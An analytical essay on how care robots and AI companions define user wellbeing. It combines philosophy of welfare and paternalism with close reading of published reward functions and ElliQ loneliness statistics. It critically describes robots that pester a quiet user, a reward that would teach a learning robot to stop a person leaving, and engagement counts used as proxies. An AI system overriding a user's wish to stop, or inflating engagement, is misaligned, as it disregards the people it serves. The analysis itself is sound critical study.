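# How care and companion AI systems encode the wellbeing of their users

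## The objective of a care system and three accounts of wellbeing

Care robots and AI companions help older, ill or disabled people through the day or keep them company. At any moment, such a system may speak, prompt the user, call for help or do nothing, depending on its working definition of what is good for that user. This definition is rarely presented as a definition, and may be a formula, a schedule, a questionnaire scale, a statistical model of the user's habits or a page of written policy. It matters most for someone who would rather sit quietly and be left alone, because it determines whether the system interrupts them.

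### The systems and their objectives

*Socially assistive robots and meaningful work* (Voinea and Wangmo, 2025) divides care robots into service robots, which help with physical care such as lifting, feeding and monitoring, and companion robots, which talk with people to ease loneliness or ward off cognitive decline. A finer classification that also includes programs without a body has five categories.

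Therapy robots are used in treatment and dementia care. Hospitals and care homes in France are testing conversational robots with people who have Alzheimer's disease, according to Euronews' *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer’s* (2026). Household care robots do jobs around the home. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes one in New Hampshire called Stretch 4, a wheeled machine with a screen for a face. Several times a day it rolls into the living room of Brian Marquis, who is 59 and has dementia, and asks whether he wants to exercise. If he says yes, the screen plays a workout video. The robot also prompts him to eat lunch and drink water.

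Tabletop companions stay in one place and talk. The best known is Intuition Robotics' ElliQ, which looks more like a desk lamp than a person. It has a head that turns and lights up, a touchscreen, and a physical button that wakes or mutes it. Origo's *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026) reports that New York State has given the device to more than 900 older people. Unlike an ordinary voice assistant, ElliQ starts conversations itself and stores personal details from earlier ones. If a user mentions a sore back, it will ask about it later. Companion chatbots such as Replika have no body and talk with users on a phone or computer. Monitoring agents are silent most of the time. An Apple Watch, for example, can call the emergency services after it detects a hard fall and the wearer does not move.

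An objective is whatever a system's makers have built or trained it to bring about. Sometimes one can read it off the behaviour: the prompts of the New Hampshire robot aim at exercise, food and water. In systems that learn, designers often write the objective as a reward function, a formula that scores each step of an interaction. Training then adjusts the system so that the total score over time comes out as large as possible. A simple reward function adds up several concerns, each with its own weight:

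reward = (w₁ × comfort) + (w₂ × activity) + …

*Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (2025), a proposal for machines that respond to emotion, recommends weights of this sort, arguing that people's emotional needs conflict and no system can meet them all. Its reward would favour positive feelings over negative ones without letting immediate gratification undermine long-term wellbeing.

The weights strongly affect what the robot does. Suppose (the numbers are made up) that an afternoon's rest scores 4 for comfort and 0 for activity, while an afternoon with a walk scores 1 for comfort and 2 for activity. With both weights at 1, rest wins by 4 to 3, and the robot does best to keep quiet. If the designer doubles the weight on activity, the walk wins by 5 to 4, and the robot starts prompting. The person hasn't changed, but the designer has taken a different view of what is good for her. Philosophers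 have fairly well-developed positions on that question.

### Three accounts of wellbeing

Wellbeing, in the philosophical sense, is what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is useful for getting it. In *Welfare*, Heathwood (2010) separates the question of what wellbeing is from the question of what causes a life to go well, which is the one psychologists and self-help books usually answer. His examples of such causes include regular exercise and staying in touch with friends, the kinds of activity that care robots prompt. A robot that gets someone out for a walk may have supplied only a means to wellbeing, and one can still ask what the walk was good for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out the three standard kinds of answer.

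Hedonism is the view that a life goes better the more its pleasure outweighs its pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration, so on his version three hours of mild contentment can outweigh ten minutes of lively fun. The main argument for hedonism is that it is hard to see how anything could benefit someone who gets no enjoyment from it. Robert Nozick raised the main objection by imagining an experience machine, which would give a person any experiences she liked for the rest of her life without her knowing they were unreal. Many people would refuse to plug in, so they seem to care about more than how things feel.

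Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, gives a version of the thought experiment set in a nursing home, where staff could strap residents to their beds and keep them in continuous ecstasy on morphine. This would plainly be a bad way to care for them. The objection is less decisive than it looks, though, because hedonists can reply that people who value real activities for their own sake end up with more pleasure than people who chase pleasure directly. That would explain why the experience machine repels us even if pleasure is all that counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism after only a quick look at the thought experiment.

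On preference-based accounts, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants, whether or not she feels satisfied. These accounts can handle the experience machine, since someone who wants to write a novel has not written one by hallucinating it. They also tie a person's good to what she cares about. Economists have had a more practical motive for using them, since they can observe choices and infer a ranking of preferences from them, but cannot observe pleasure directly.

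It is hard to say which preferences count towards wellbeing. *Well-Being in Philosophy, Psychology and Economics* (Brey, 2012) describes an impulsive adolescent who takes up crime and drugs. He gets what he wants at the moment but ruins his life, which is a problem for an account that counts only current preferences. Counting preferences over a whole life might avoid this problem, but adding up the satisfied ones is not enough, as Derek Parfit showed with an imaginary drug. The drug gives no pleasure but produces a strong craving every morning, which a free supply satisfies at once. An addict would satisfy thousands of desires and be no better off. The whole-life account should therefore give priority to what people want for their lives overall, since most people do not want to be addicts.

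Even this doesn't resolve the case of an orphan who grew up in a monastery. He could leave to work as a cook or a gardener, but he has no idea what those lives are like, so he stays, and he may well have missed something better. The natural fix is to ask what he would want if he knew the facts. But Heathwood points out that his ideally informed self might love caviar and experimental music, which his actual self hates, and getting them would do him no good.

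On the strict reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, giving a person something she does not want now, but would want if informed, satisfies none of her desires. Anyone who still calls it a benefit holds an objective-list theory under another name. So a designer who defends a robot's persistence by saying "she would want the walk if she knew how much good it would do her" may no longer be appealing to her preferences.

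Objective-list accounts hold that some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Among the lists Brey gives, James Griffin's includes accomplishment, understanding, enjoyment, deep personal relationships and autonomy, and John Finnis's includes play, friendship and religion. Perfectionists say the common feature of such items is that each develops human nature. Martha Nussbaum's list consists of capabilities, which are real opportunities to do or be something. A person may decline to use them.

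The argument for an objective-list account of wellbeing is that people can be satisfied with too little. Sparrow imagines a nursing home with no human staff, where cheerful residents chat all day with robots, and argues that their lives are still going badly. They lack recognition (relationships in which others acknowledge them as particular, valued people) and respect (having their ends count equally with other people's). He thinks machines cannot provide either, and that even a resident with severe dementia is worse off without recognition and respect, whether or not they are aware of it.

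Heathwood's example of a carpenter counts against objective list theories. The carpenter finds intellectual work hollow and is happy with his trade and his softball, and it is hard to believe that studying organic chemistry for its own sake would make his life any better for him. If so, a form of recognition that the resident can neither notice nor miss may not make the resident's life better either. Sparrow's case depends on there being a difference between the two. List theories also have trouble comparing goods, since nobody has a scale for weighing a little friendship against a lot of knowledge. Hybrid theories try to meet the objection raised by the carpenter example by counting a listed good only when the person enjoys or wants it.

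Some recent work on AI treats the rival theories as parts of a single account. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which argues that AI systems should aim at human flourishing, describes a virtuous cycle in which good character helps people reach meaningful goals, reaching them satisfies desires, and satisfied desires bring happiness. No doubt this often happens, and when it does, a designer hardly needs to choose between the theories. The choice becomes pressing only when someone has some of these goods without the others, as when she is enjoying herself and getting what she wants but doing none of the things on the list.

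### Paternalism

An objective list of goods does not by itself entitle anyone to impose those goods on others. Someone can think that friendship would be good for a recluse and also that nobody may force friends on him, and the list can include autonomy. Paternalism goes further by overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* proposes three conditions: one party interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, does so without consent, and does so only because it believes the other will be better off. These conditions can apply to a robot's conduct even if the robot has no beliefs, because the relevant belief can belong to the designer who wrote the objective or the daughter who set up the reminders.

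Offering a walk once and accepting the answer does not meet the first condition. Switching off someone's radio until she gets up, for her health and without her agreement, meets all three. Asking her every twenty minutes until she gives in is harder to classify, because it takes no option away. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider first condition that includes interfering with a person's decision-making, so it covers this repeated asking. The wider condition suits care systems better, because nearly all of them can pester users but few can forbid them anything. It would also cover some of what Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call nudges, which are changes in how someone presents a choice, such as starting an exercise video unless the user cancels it, that predictably alter what people do while leaving every option open.

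Paternalists differ over when interference is justified. A soft paternalist allows it only to establish whether the person is acting voluntarily and knows the facts. In John Stuart Mill's example, a man is about to walk onto a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist may stop him to find out whether he knows about the damage, but must let him go if he does. A hard paternalist would sometimes hold him back even if he knew. A separate distinction is between weak paternalists, who interfere when people choose poor means to their own ends, and strong paternalists, who also interfere with the ends. A weak paternalist might insist that someone who wants to go to the park use a walking frame, but only a strong paternalist would insist that someone go to the park when they don't want to.

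### Proxy measures

Wellbeing is hard to measure on any of the three accounts. No sensor detects contentment or friendship directly, so systems use proxy measures. Plant's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* explains that a proxy measure is an indirect measure that people expect to correlate well with what interests them, and that they can use when they can't measure the thing itself. Economists have long used income as a proxy for wellbeing.

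Plant distinguishes the theory of wellbeing from the proxy used to measure it. He argues that wellbeing does not consist in being satisfied with one's life, but he still thinks it is worth asking people how satisfied they are on a scale from 0 to 10. That question takes about 30 seconds, while having someone go through the previous day and score each episode takes about 40 minutes. Because the different theories broadly agree about which lives are better and worse, a quick measure that works for one may also work for the others.

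That agreement is less reliable in care systems. These systems can most easily log engagement, meaning how much a person responds to or uses the system, through measures such as replies and minutes of use. Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026) cites an average of 60 interactions a day in a pilot programme and adds that 95% of participants reported less loneliness. Both figures come from the seller, but the loneliness figure is a better proxy because it is based on participants' reports of something that matters on all three accounts. A user could reach 60 interactions a day because she enjoys the talk or because she is answering a machine that keeps starting it. If training rewards a system for raising the count, an obvious way to do so is to talk more, which may not benefit anyone.

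A user's refusal is also a proxy for her wellbeing. When she turns down a walk, her "no" is evidence of what she wants, and on some accounts what she wants is evidence of what is good for her. But she may turn down a walk she wants, or not want one that would be good for her.

### Ruth

Ruth, an invented example, is 84 and lives alone. She spends her afternoons in a chair with the radio on and turns down most suggestions, such as a walk, a quiz or a phone call. The example has four versions.

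- (a) Ruth is content. She likes the radio and the quiet, she knows perfectly well what else she could be doing, and she has chosen this.
- (b) Ruth is in pain. Her hip hurts when she stands up. She would like to go out and says no because of the hip, which she has not mentioned to anyone.
- (c) Ruth is depressed. She says no because nothing seems worth the trouble, including things she used to love.
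- (d) Ruth has dementia and was once a keen walker. She cannot reliably explain why she stays in the chair. She may be enjoying the radio, or she may have the apathy, a lasting loss of motivation, that is common in dementia.

An observer would see the same woman in the same chair on all four afternoons and hear the same "no, thank you", but the accounts of wellbeing treat the afternoons differently. To a hedonist, it matters a great deal that the first Ruth is enjoying herself and the second is hurting. An account based on actual preferences works for (a) but has trouble with (c). Sparrow raises this difficulty when he asks about a deeply depressed person who wants all the projects she once valued to collapse. Satisfying that desire does not seem to benefit her. Whole-life preferences may give no answer in (d), because Ruth may no longer be able to form a view of her life as a whole. Plant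 objects that theories that base wellbeing on such views would leave people who cannot form them with no wellbeing at all, neither high nor low, which he finds unacceptable. On an objective-list account, something may be missing from all four afternoons, and a defender of that account then has to say whether the first Ruth's contented refusal settles the matter.

A system in Ruth's living room can observe only the chair, the radio and her refusals, and it acts on the objective its developers set. What does each kind of objective make it do for each Ruth?

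## Rewards built from responses and mood in therapy robots

Researchers who train therapy robots often publish the complete formula for the robot's objective, so readers can work out how it applies to a quiet person. *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives one for a simulated robot that leads reminiscence therapy, in which a person with dementia looks at old photographs or hears familiar music and talks about the memories they bring back. The formula is meant to get the person talking and keep her in a good mood.

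### From reward to behaviour

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. In each round, the system records the person's state, takes an action, records the person's next state and receives a reward. Over many rounds, it estimates how much reward each action leads to in each state. After training, it takes the action with the highest estimate for the person's current state.

Each state in this simulation combines the person's last response (relevant, irrelevant or missing), her emotion (negative, neutral or positive) and whether she is confused, which makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 states. The robot can ask an easy question (such as one she can answer with yes or no), a moderately hard question or a hard, open-ended one. It can also repeat the question, explain it or comfort her. A seventh action, giving her a choice, follows a fixed rule, so the robot does not learn when to use it.

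The training method, Q-learning, keeps a table with one entry for every pairing of a state with a learnable action, which here means 18 × 6 = 108 entries. All of them start at zero. After each round the method corrects the entry for the action the robot has just taken:

new entry = old entry + 0.05 × (reward + 0.95 × best entry for the next state − old entry)

The 0.05 limits how far a single round can move an entry. The 0.95 makes a reward worth 5% less if it arrives one round later. Suppose the robot puts an easy question to someone who is silent, happy and unconfused, and she stays that way. The round earns 2 points (the next part explains why), so the entry rises from 0 to 0.1. Another such round takes it to about 0.2. If she stayed like that forever, the entry would settle at 40, because 2 + 0.95 × 40 is 40 again. A single penalty of 200 points would take an entry from 0 to −10. In one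 round out of ten the robot acts at random, so that it keeps trying actions with low values in the table. Zhao and colleagues repeated this process over 45,000 simulated sessions.

Nothing in the procedure refers to therapy or to anyone's good. Whatever the robot is to care about has to enter through the reward.

### What each round is worth

The reward for a round is the sum of a response score, an emotion score and a confusion score, plus a large amount when the session ends.

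| Part of the reward | What happens | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Response | None, whatever the robot did | −2 |
| | Irrelevant, to a hard question | +1.75 |
| | Irrelevant, to a moderately hard question | +0.75 |
| | Irrelevant, after any other action | +0.30 |
| | Relevant, to a hard question | +3 |
| | Relevant, to a moderately hard question | +2 |
| | Relevant, after any other action | +0.75 |
| Emotion | Negative | −3 |
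| | Neutral | +1 |
| | Positive | +2 |
| Confusion | Confused | −2.5 |
| | Not confused | +2 |
| End of session | The person stops early | −200 |
| | The session reaches its end | +15 |

A session ends after 50 rounds, or sooner if the robot gets through all its photographs and songs. The reward also includes a bonus for moving on to a new photograph or song, which is not counted in the sums here, and an optional extra per round that is zero by default.

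A round earns the most when a happy, unconfused person gives a relevant answer to a hard question, which scores 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. If the same person says nothing, the round scores −2 + 2 + 2 = 2. Quiet contentment therefore still earns a positive reward, but less than a third of the reward for happy conversation.

An unhappy woman who gives a relevant answer to a hard question earns 3 − 3 + 2 = 2, the same as a happy woman who doesn't answer. A hedonist could not accept this. Either the formula treats talking as good in itself, as an objective list theory might, or it uses talking as a proxy for some later benefit of the therapy. The formula has no term for whether she wants to talk under either interpretation.

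The 200-point penalty for an early stop is much larger than any other term in the reward. It takes 29 of the best rounds, at 7 points each, to make up for it. If a contented woman gives ten perfect rounds and then says she has had enough, her session scores 70 − 200 = −130. If another woman sits in contented silence through all 50 rounds while the robot keeps asking, her session scores 100 + 15 = 115. The silent session scores 245 points more, though most people would say the short one had gone better. Discounting later rewards at 5% a round narrows the gap, but the silent session still scores higher, with a value of about 38 from the first round compared with about −70 for the short one.

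### The policy that training produced

A policy specifies which action to take in each state. Zhao and colleagues print theirs as a string of 18 numbers, which decodes as follows.

| Emotion and confusion | No response | Irrelevant response | Relevant response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, not confused | Comfort | Comfort | Comfort |
| Negative, confused | Explain | Explain | Repeat |
| Neutral, not confused | Easy question | Easy question | Easy question |
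| Neutral, confused | Explain | Explain | Explain |
| Positive, not confused | Easy question | Easy question | Moderately hard question |
| Positive, confused | Explain | Explain | Explain |

When a person is silent, happy and unconfused, the table returns an easy question, and it keeps doing so until round 50 if she stays silent and happy. The table has no "stop" or "stay quiet" entries because the robot has no such actions. It also never returns a hard question, so the seven-point round cannot occur under it. The best available round is worth 6 points, and one early stop cancels the points from 34 such rounds.

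The researchers then placed this table in the instructions for GPT-5, a large language model, so that it could hold a conversation. GPT-5 estimates the patient's state from what she says, looks up the action in the table, and writes the robot's reply. The researchers instructed it never to invent an action.

The contented Ruth is silent and happy, so this robot asks her an easy question. The Ruth whose hip hurts may look unhappy, in which case the robot comforts her and perhaps suggests a lighter topic, but it has no state for pain and no action for asking about it. The robot comforts the depressed Ruth if it detects a negative mood and asks her an easy question if she only seems flat. The Ruth with dementia could get any of these responses. The robot does respond to mood, but only with more conversation.

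### What makes a simulated patient stop

The simulated patient comes from an earlier model in *Learning-Based Strategy Design for Robot-Assisted Reminiscence Therapy Based on a Developed Model* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The model consists of probabilities of moving between the 18 states. A harder question, for example, makes a relevant answer less likely and confusion more likely. The robot lets the patient choose whether to stop, carry on or change the photograph only after she has been confused or in a negative mood twice in a row. She cannot end the session at any other time.

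The simulator's patients leave early only when they are upset or confused, so it cannot represent a contented woman who stops after ten rounds. This makes the 200-point penalty more reasonable than it first looks. An early stop in the simulation always follows two bad rounds, so the penalty in effect discourages the robot from letting patients become upset or confused. But a real person can be cheerful and say "that's enough for today", and unless someone rewrites the formula, her leaving counts as the worst thing that can happen in a session. GPT-5 follows a fixed table and would not learn from the event, but a robot that kept training would learn to stop her from leaving.

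Yuan and colleagues used no such penalty, so when a session stopped early their robot lost only the rewards it might have earned in the remaining rounds. They also tried a second version of the response scores, in which a relevant answer to a hard question scored 10 points instead of 3. Under that version, the robot earns 9 points when an unhappy person gives such an answer and still earns 2 when a happy person stays silent. The paper includes one complete session, run with the first version of the scores. In four of its rounds the patient is silent, happy and unconfused, and each time the robot asks another easy question.

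In their later results, Zhao and colleagues report the proportion of sessions that last at least 40 rounds and treat a high proportion as success. They also count sessions that score above 150 or below 50. The silent session, at 115, falls between those thresholds, and the short happy one scores far below 50. Since the reward itself favors long sessions, these measures mostly confirm that training worked and don't show whether long sessions are good for people.

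Two nurse practitioners who specialise in dementia reviewed the causal graph, a diagram of which robot actions affect which patient states, and found that it fitted what they knew of dementia care. They did not review the points in the reward table. They also suggested improvements to the list of states, which the researchers set aside as outside the scope of the work. The graph and the estimates of how well each action works both came from simulated sessions. For someone silent, happy and unconfused, comforting was estimated to be about 6.9 points worse than asking an easy question. Every estimate compares an action with asking an easy question, so there is no estimate for saying nothing. No patient took part in these experiments, and the probabilities in the 2021 model are based on qualitative studies of dementia care rather than measured sessions.

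### Reading mood from a face

The simulator can give the robot an exact measure of how the person feels. Researchers who train chatbots on mood often use simulated users in the same way. *RLVER* (2025) describes a simulated user with an emotion score between 0 and 100 that changes after each reply. The reward is the final score divided by 100. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) uses a coarser scale of +1, 0 and −1 for a simulated user's positive, neutral or negative emotion. Training reinforces a reply only if it leaves the user feeling better than alternative replies would have. Rewards of this kind come close to pure hedonism, although the feelings they measure are simulated.

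A home robot has to infer how its user feels from her face, voice and words. *Technical Challenges for Smooth Interaction With Seniors With Dementia* reports that developers have tuned facial-expression software mainly to younger adults and posed expressions, and that few reliable techniques exist for the spontaneous expressions of people with dementia. *Remembering past emotions* notes that software can mistake folds and wrinkles for expressions, and that glasses can hide the area around the eyes. *Detecting Dementia from Face-Related Features with Automated Computational Methods* cites earlier work in which some kinds of dementia seem to leave people with fewer or less clear expressions.

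*Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* compared the program FaceReader with trained human coding and found only low to moderate agreement. When the program detected a facial movement, it was right less often on older faces than on younger ones, though the other measures of quality showed no age gap. The paper concludes that the software still needs a human observer. This is a problem for the Ruth with the sore hip, because her face may be the only sign of her pain.

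Such errors directly affect the robot's calculations. *Facial emotion mimicry in older adults with and without cognitive impairments* notes that others may read an older person's neutral face as more negative than she intends. If a robot makes that mistake, the emotion score drops from +1 to −3, and the robot comforts a silent person instead of asking an easy question. If it makes the mistake twice in a row, the fixed rule applies and the robot offers the chance to stop, which a contented Ruth would not otherwise receive.

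A patient's words can also be misleading. Zhao and colleagues observed that when a patient could not say any more about a topic, GPT-5 sometimes classified her as confused when she was actually disengaged or off topic. The policy then calls for explaining the question again, even though she may have lost interest in it.

Some evidence, however, suggests that software can detect pleasure that involves no conversation, as a robot would need to do to recognise Ruth's enjoyment of the radio. In *The Effectiveness of Facial Expression Recognition in Detecting Emotional Responses*, Liu, Wang and Yu (2021) played music, the sound of a stream and birdsong to older people with dementia in a care facility. The FaceReader software registered more positive expressions with each sound than with none. But group averages can differ even when many individual readings are wrong, and a robot that trains on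 one woman's face needs accurate readings of her in every round.

### Rewards in daily tasks, physiotherapy and activity coaching

A robot that has the option to hold back help will not necessarily use it. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning and AI Agents for Adaptive Robotic Interaction and Assistance* (Yuan, Hasnaeen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a robot that helps a person with dementia through tasks such as picking out groceries. The robot gains 50 points when the person completes a step, loses 10 when the person skips one, and loses 1 when the person disengages, which includes going quiet. It can offer no assistance, an encouragement, a hint or an instruction. If the person completes the step, an encouragement reduces the 50 points by 1, a hint by 3 and an instruction by 5.

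The formula thus favours leaving people alone when they are managing, yet the final policy gives a hint even to someone who is not forgetful, confused, angry or disengaged. This is probably because the simulated patient, without help, has a base chance of 30% of becoming forgetful at each step and the same chance of becoming confused, whereas a hint reduces both chances to zero. Avoiding those risks is worth losing 3 points out of 50. Yuan and colleagues then use a language model to put the chosen action into words, and even when that action is "no assistance", the robot still speaks to state the task.

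In physiotherapy the reward counts effort. Bettosi, Baillie and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning for Social Robot-Led Physiotherapy*, trained a robot to decide how many repetitions of an arm exercise to ask for. For exertion scores from 3 to 8, their reward before rescaling is:

reward = 0.8 × (repetitions done ÷ repetitions expected)² + 0.2 × (1 − (exertion − 3)² ÷ 3)

"Expected" means what the patient can manage that day, and exertion is how hard the exercise felt to her on a scale where 3 is moderate and 10 is the maximum. The reward includes exertion because a robot rewarded only for repetitions would push patients and risk injuring them.

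Suppose a patient can manage ten repetitions. If the robot asks for ten and she finds it moderate, the reward is 1. If it asks for slightly too many, she still does ten in the simulation but tires more, and an exertion score of 4 gives a reward of about 0.93. Asking for nine gives at most 0.85. The robot therefore gets a higher reward for asking for slightly too many repetitions than for too few. On simulated bad days, the trained policy asked for more than patients could manage, by about one repetition for those with average or high tolerance.

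This design has a clear advantage over the reminiscence robot because it asks the patient how the exercise felt. One sample answer, which mentions that the arm is still painful, scores 7, so if Ruth admitted that something hurt, her answer would affect the reward. GPT-4 scored such answers within one point of a physiotherapist's score 94% of the time, but matched it exactly only 48% of the time. The patient still cannot end the session. The robot can cut the planned repetitions by up to 70%, but the simulated patient always does at least one. Bettosi and colleagues based the simulated patient's behaviour on 33 clinicians and trainees who acted as patients, and they have not yet tested the policy on real patients.

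Activity coaches, which send suggestions to a phone, have moved from counting steps towards asking about feelings. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) assessed an early system by the steps people took in the 30 minutes after each moment when it could send a suggestion, so time spent sitting counted for nothing, even if it was pleasant. Seven of the first eight participants walked more than in a week without suggestions, and the average gain was 125 steps.

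*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor for people recovering from heart disease. Its reward comes from a weekly questionnaire on how being active feels. The system decides twice a day, from Monday to Saturday, whether to send a suggestion. Users can also pause suggestions.

The model behind it allows for the possibility that too many suggestions now become a burden and lead to worse feelings about activity later. It also treats an unanswered survey as a sign of that burden. This seems more sensible than the reminiscence robot's formula, in which silence lowers the score of the round and the robot asks again.

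Even so, the reward measures only how a person feels about exercise. Liu and colleagues chose this measure because they wanted people to stay active, and people who enjoy exercise tend to keep it up. If Ruth loved her radio but was indifferent to walks, she would score poorly on the questionnaire. The algorithm also keeps the chance of a suggestion at 10% or higher so that the data stay useful. Someone who would be better off without suggestions would therefore still get a little over one a week on average, unless she switched them off.

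The researchers compare every version of the learning system with never sending a suggestion, which was not done for the reminiscence robot. So far the results come from simulations based on 28 people. Only one version did better than sending suggestions at random, and its advantage was clear only when the simulation gave suggestions large benefits. The trial with patients is due to begin in autumn 2026.

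### The therapeutic defence

The designers of therapy robots can fairly reply that their sessions have a therapeutic aim. People come to reminiscence therapy to reminisce, and Yuan and colleagues cite evidence that it improves mood, communication and quality of life. A good therapist doesn't end a session the first time someone goes silent. The question may just have been too hard, in which case it is kind to ask an easier one.

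Counting sessions can make sense for the same reason, since a treatment cannot help people who don't do it. *Co-STAR* (2026) reports on a robot that spent a week in nine homes giving people with dementia structured mental exercises. The participants completed 31 sessions, and six of the nine households reached the usual benchmark of two a week. Participants also described the sessions as enjoyable, and four asked to keep the robot for longer, which is better evidence than the count alone.

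This defence justifies a second question, and perhaps a fifth, but not a fiftieth, because a patient who agrees to start a session has not agreed to finish it. A therapist whose cheerful client asks to stop will let her, and will not regard the session as a disaster. Zhao and colleagues tell GPT-5 what to do if the patient brings up a new topic, but not what to do if the patient wants to leave.

The defence also requires a session that the person chose to start and that has an end. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their approach could provide automatic therapy for people with dementia who live alone. In a home like Ruth's, there may be no therapist to start and end the session, and a robot could easily misclassify an afternoon by the radio as one long failure to respond.

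They also accept that the right reward may depend on someone's personality and needs, and they plan to adjust it with therapists and people with dementia. The contented Ruth would presumably ask them to stop deducting points for silence. Her quiet rounds would then earn 4 points instead of 2, but the robot would keep asking questions, because all seven of its actions involve saying something to her.

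## Time spent with the system as the working goal of companions

Unlike a therapy session, a companion product stays in someone's home all day for months. Companies rarely publish a reward function for such a product, so outsiders cannot determine its objective as they can for the reminiscence robot. Companies do disclose some of what they record, what they report to the agencies that pay for the product, and what they change between versions. For the tabletop companion ElliQ, much of this information concerns how often people use the device.

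### What ElliQ's maker records and adjusts

Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024), some of whom are company staff, give the fullest account of how the device works in *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*. A camera and microphone sense what is going on in the room. A proprietary algorithm determines when the robot speaks and what it suggests, based on the user's past behaviour, the sentiment of what she says, her earlier preferences and the time of day. The paper also explains how to classify a user's "trust" in the robot by the frequency, variety, consistency and conversational depth of her use.

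This is an odd measure of trust. A contented Ruth might trust the device completely but score low because she prefers the radio, while someone who asks it anxious questions all day would score high.

About 200 people aged 62 to 97 tried the ElliQ robot in 2018 and 2019. The company used data on how they used it, along with interviews and some video, to set how often ElliQ starts conversations and which activities it offers. It noticed that the more ElliQ greeted people, the more they began talking to it unprompted. This doesn't prove that the company tunes ElliQ to maximise use, since the interviews also mattered, but the company receives usage data from every home every day and interviews people only occasionally.

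Buyers also hear a lot about usage. ElliQ users in New York average 41 interactions a day, according to Origo, and i24NEWS's *AI companion robot offers new approach to rising global loneliness* gives more than 45 for users in general. Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers* (2024) reports a 95% reduction in loneliness and explains the figure by saying that people engaged with the robot over 30 times a day, six times a week. It also reports that 75% of interactions relate to improving social, physical or mental wellbeing. But an interaction can relate to wellbeing without improving it, such as a reminder to drink water for someone who has just finished a glass.

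### Where the 95% figure comes from

New York's Office for the Aging runs the state's ElliQ programme and has a waiting list of about 300 people, according to CBS News' *AI, robotic companions helping senior New Yorkers feel less lonely*. The 95% figure comes from this programme. Broadbent and colleagues trace it to a sample of 107 older people who had used the robot for at least 30 days, and describe no comparison group.

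The figure has circulated in two versions. In September 2023 Fortune (2023) reported the office's acting director, Greg Olsen, as saying that 95% of users had reported a reduction in loneliness. The same month WAMC (2023) reported him as saying that the programme had reduced loneliness by 95%, and CBS News repeats this version. The first claim would be true if 102 of the 107 people each felt very slightly less lonely, though the average level of loneliness might hardly have changed. The second would mean that loneliness had almost disappeared.

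Some of the 107 also belonged to a larger group whose answers are public in more detail. After at least 30 days, ElliQ itself gave 278 users a short questionnaire, and 173 completed it. Of those, 80% agreed or strongly agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them, and 56% that it helped them connect with other people. Yet in *The Results Are In*, a post on the company's blog, Andruszkiewicz (2023) claims that ElliQ reduced loneliness for 95.9% of the same 173 people. The higher figure probably counts weaker answers as improvements. The quality-of-life result similarly rises from 74% to 90% when "somewhat better" answers are included.

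Eighty per cent of the 173 respondents, or 138 people, said they felt less lonely. Depending on how the 105 people who did not respond would have answered, the share among all 278 could be anywhere from 50% to 87%. The lower end deserves some weight, because respondents had used the robot on more days than non-respondents. People also judge the robot's effect for themselves, in answer to questions the robot asks.

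A comparison group would help because people who join a study often feel better for reasons unrelated to what it tests. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people felt about 0.2 standard deviations less lonely after each daily chatbot session than before it. Their loneliness also fell over the week, but it fell in the control condition too. The paper suggests that participants may have found the daily check-ins themselves caring. ElliQ's users in New York had a new device, attention from a state agency and technicians on call, any of which could have made them feel better.

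Baycrest's registry entry *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness* describes a trial designed to randomly assign people aged 70 or over to eight weeks with ElliQ or to a waiting list. The trial aimed for 100 participants and enrolled 54. The registry lists it as completed but gives no results. Cost is one obstacle to a larger trial. Broadbent told The Robot Report that giving a robot to 200 people is expensive without a big grant.

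### Controlled trials with older people

The most informative recent trial, reported in Murayama and Takase's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (2025), tested a different robot, the small BOCCO emo. The trial randomly assigned 73 lonely people who lived alone in and around Tokyo to four weeks with the robot or to no robot. The 68 who finished had an average age of 82, and almost all were women. Loneliness, on a scale from 20 to 80, fell by 3.7 points with the robot and by 0.6 without it, a difference of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). Scores on a 25-point wellbeing scale also rose by 1.9 points more in the robot group.

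This is evidence of a modest benefit. When planning the trial, the researchers treated a difference of 7 points as meaningful, and the whole interval lies below that. Participants also knew which group they were in. Depression and contact with friends and family did not change detectably.

The trial also does not show what an artificial companion can do by itself. Human operators, working in shifts around the clock, wrote BOCCO emo's replies to people's messages, and relatives could send messages through it. The robot automatically delivered only reminders, quizzes and similar routines. Participants averaged 5.5 exchanges a day, about a seventh of ElliQ's 41, although the two counts may not define an exchange in the same way. If a few thoughtful replies a day can ease loneliness, far more frequent exchanges are not obviously necessary.

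Pooled results are more favourable but uncertain. *Wired for companionship*, a meta-analysis of social robots for older people, combined 19 studies and found that loneliness fell by 0.59 standard deviations on average. The eight studies with a control group gave a larger estimate of 0.88, but the confidence interval ran from almost zero to 1.71. By comparison, the BOCCO emo result is about 0.3, using the standard deviation of 10 points that its planners assumed. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* reviewed nine studies, six of which found a significant reduction. The studies are generally small. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* found eight that met its criteria, with 611 participants in total.

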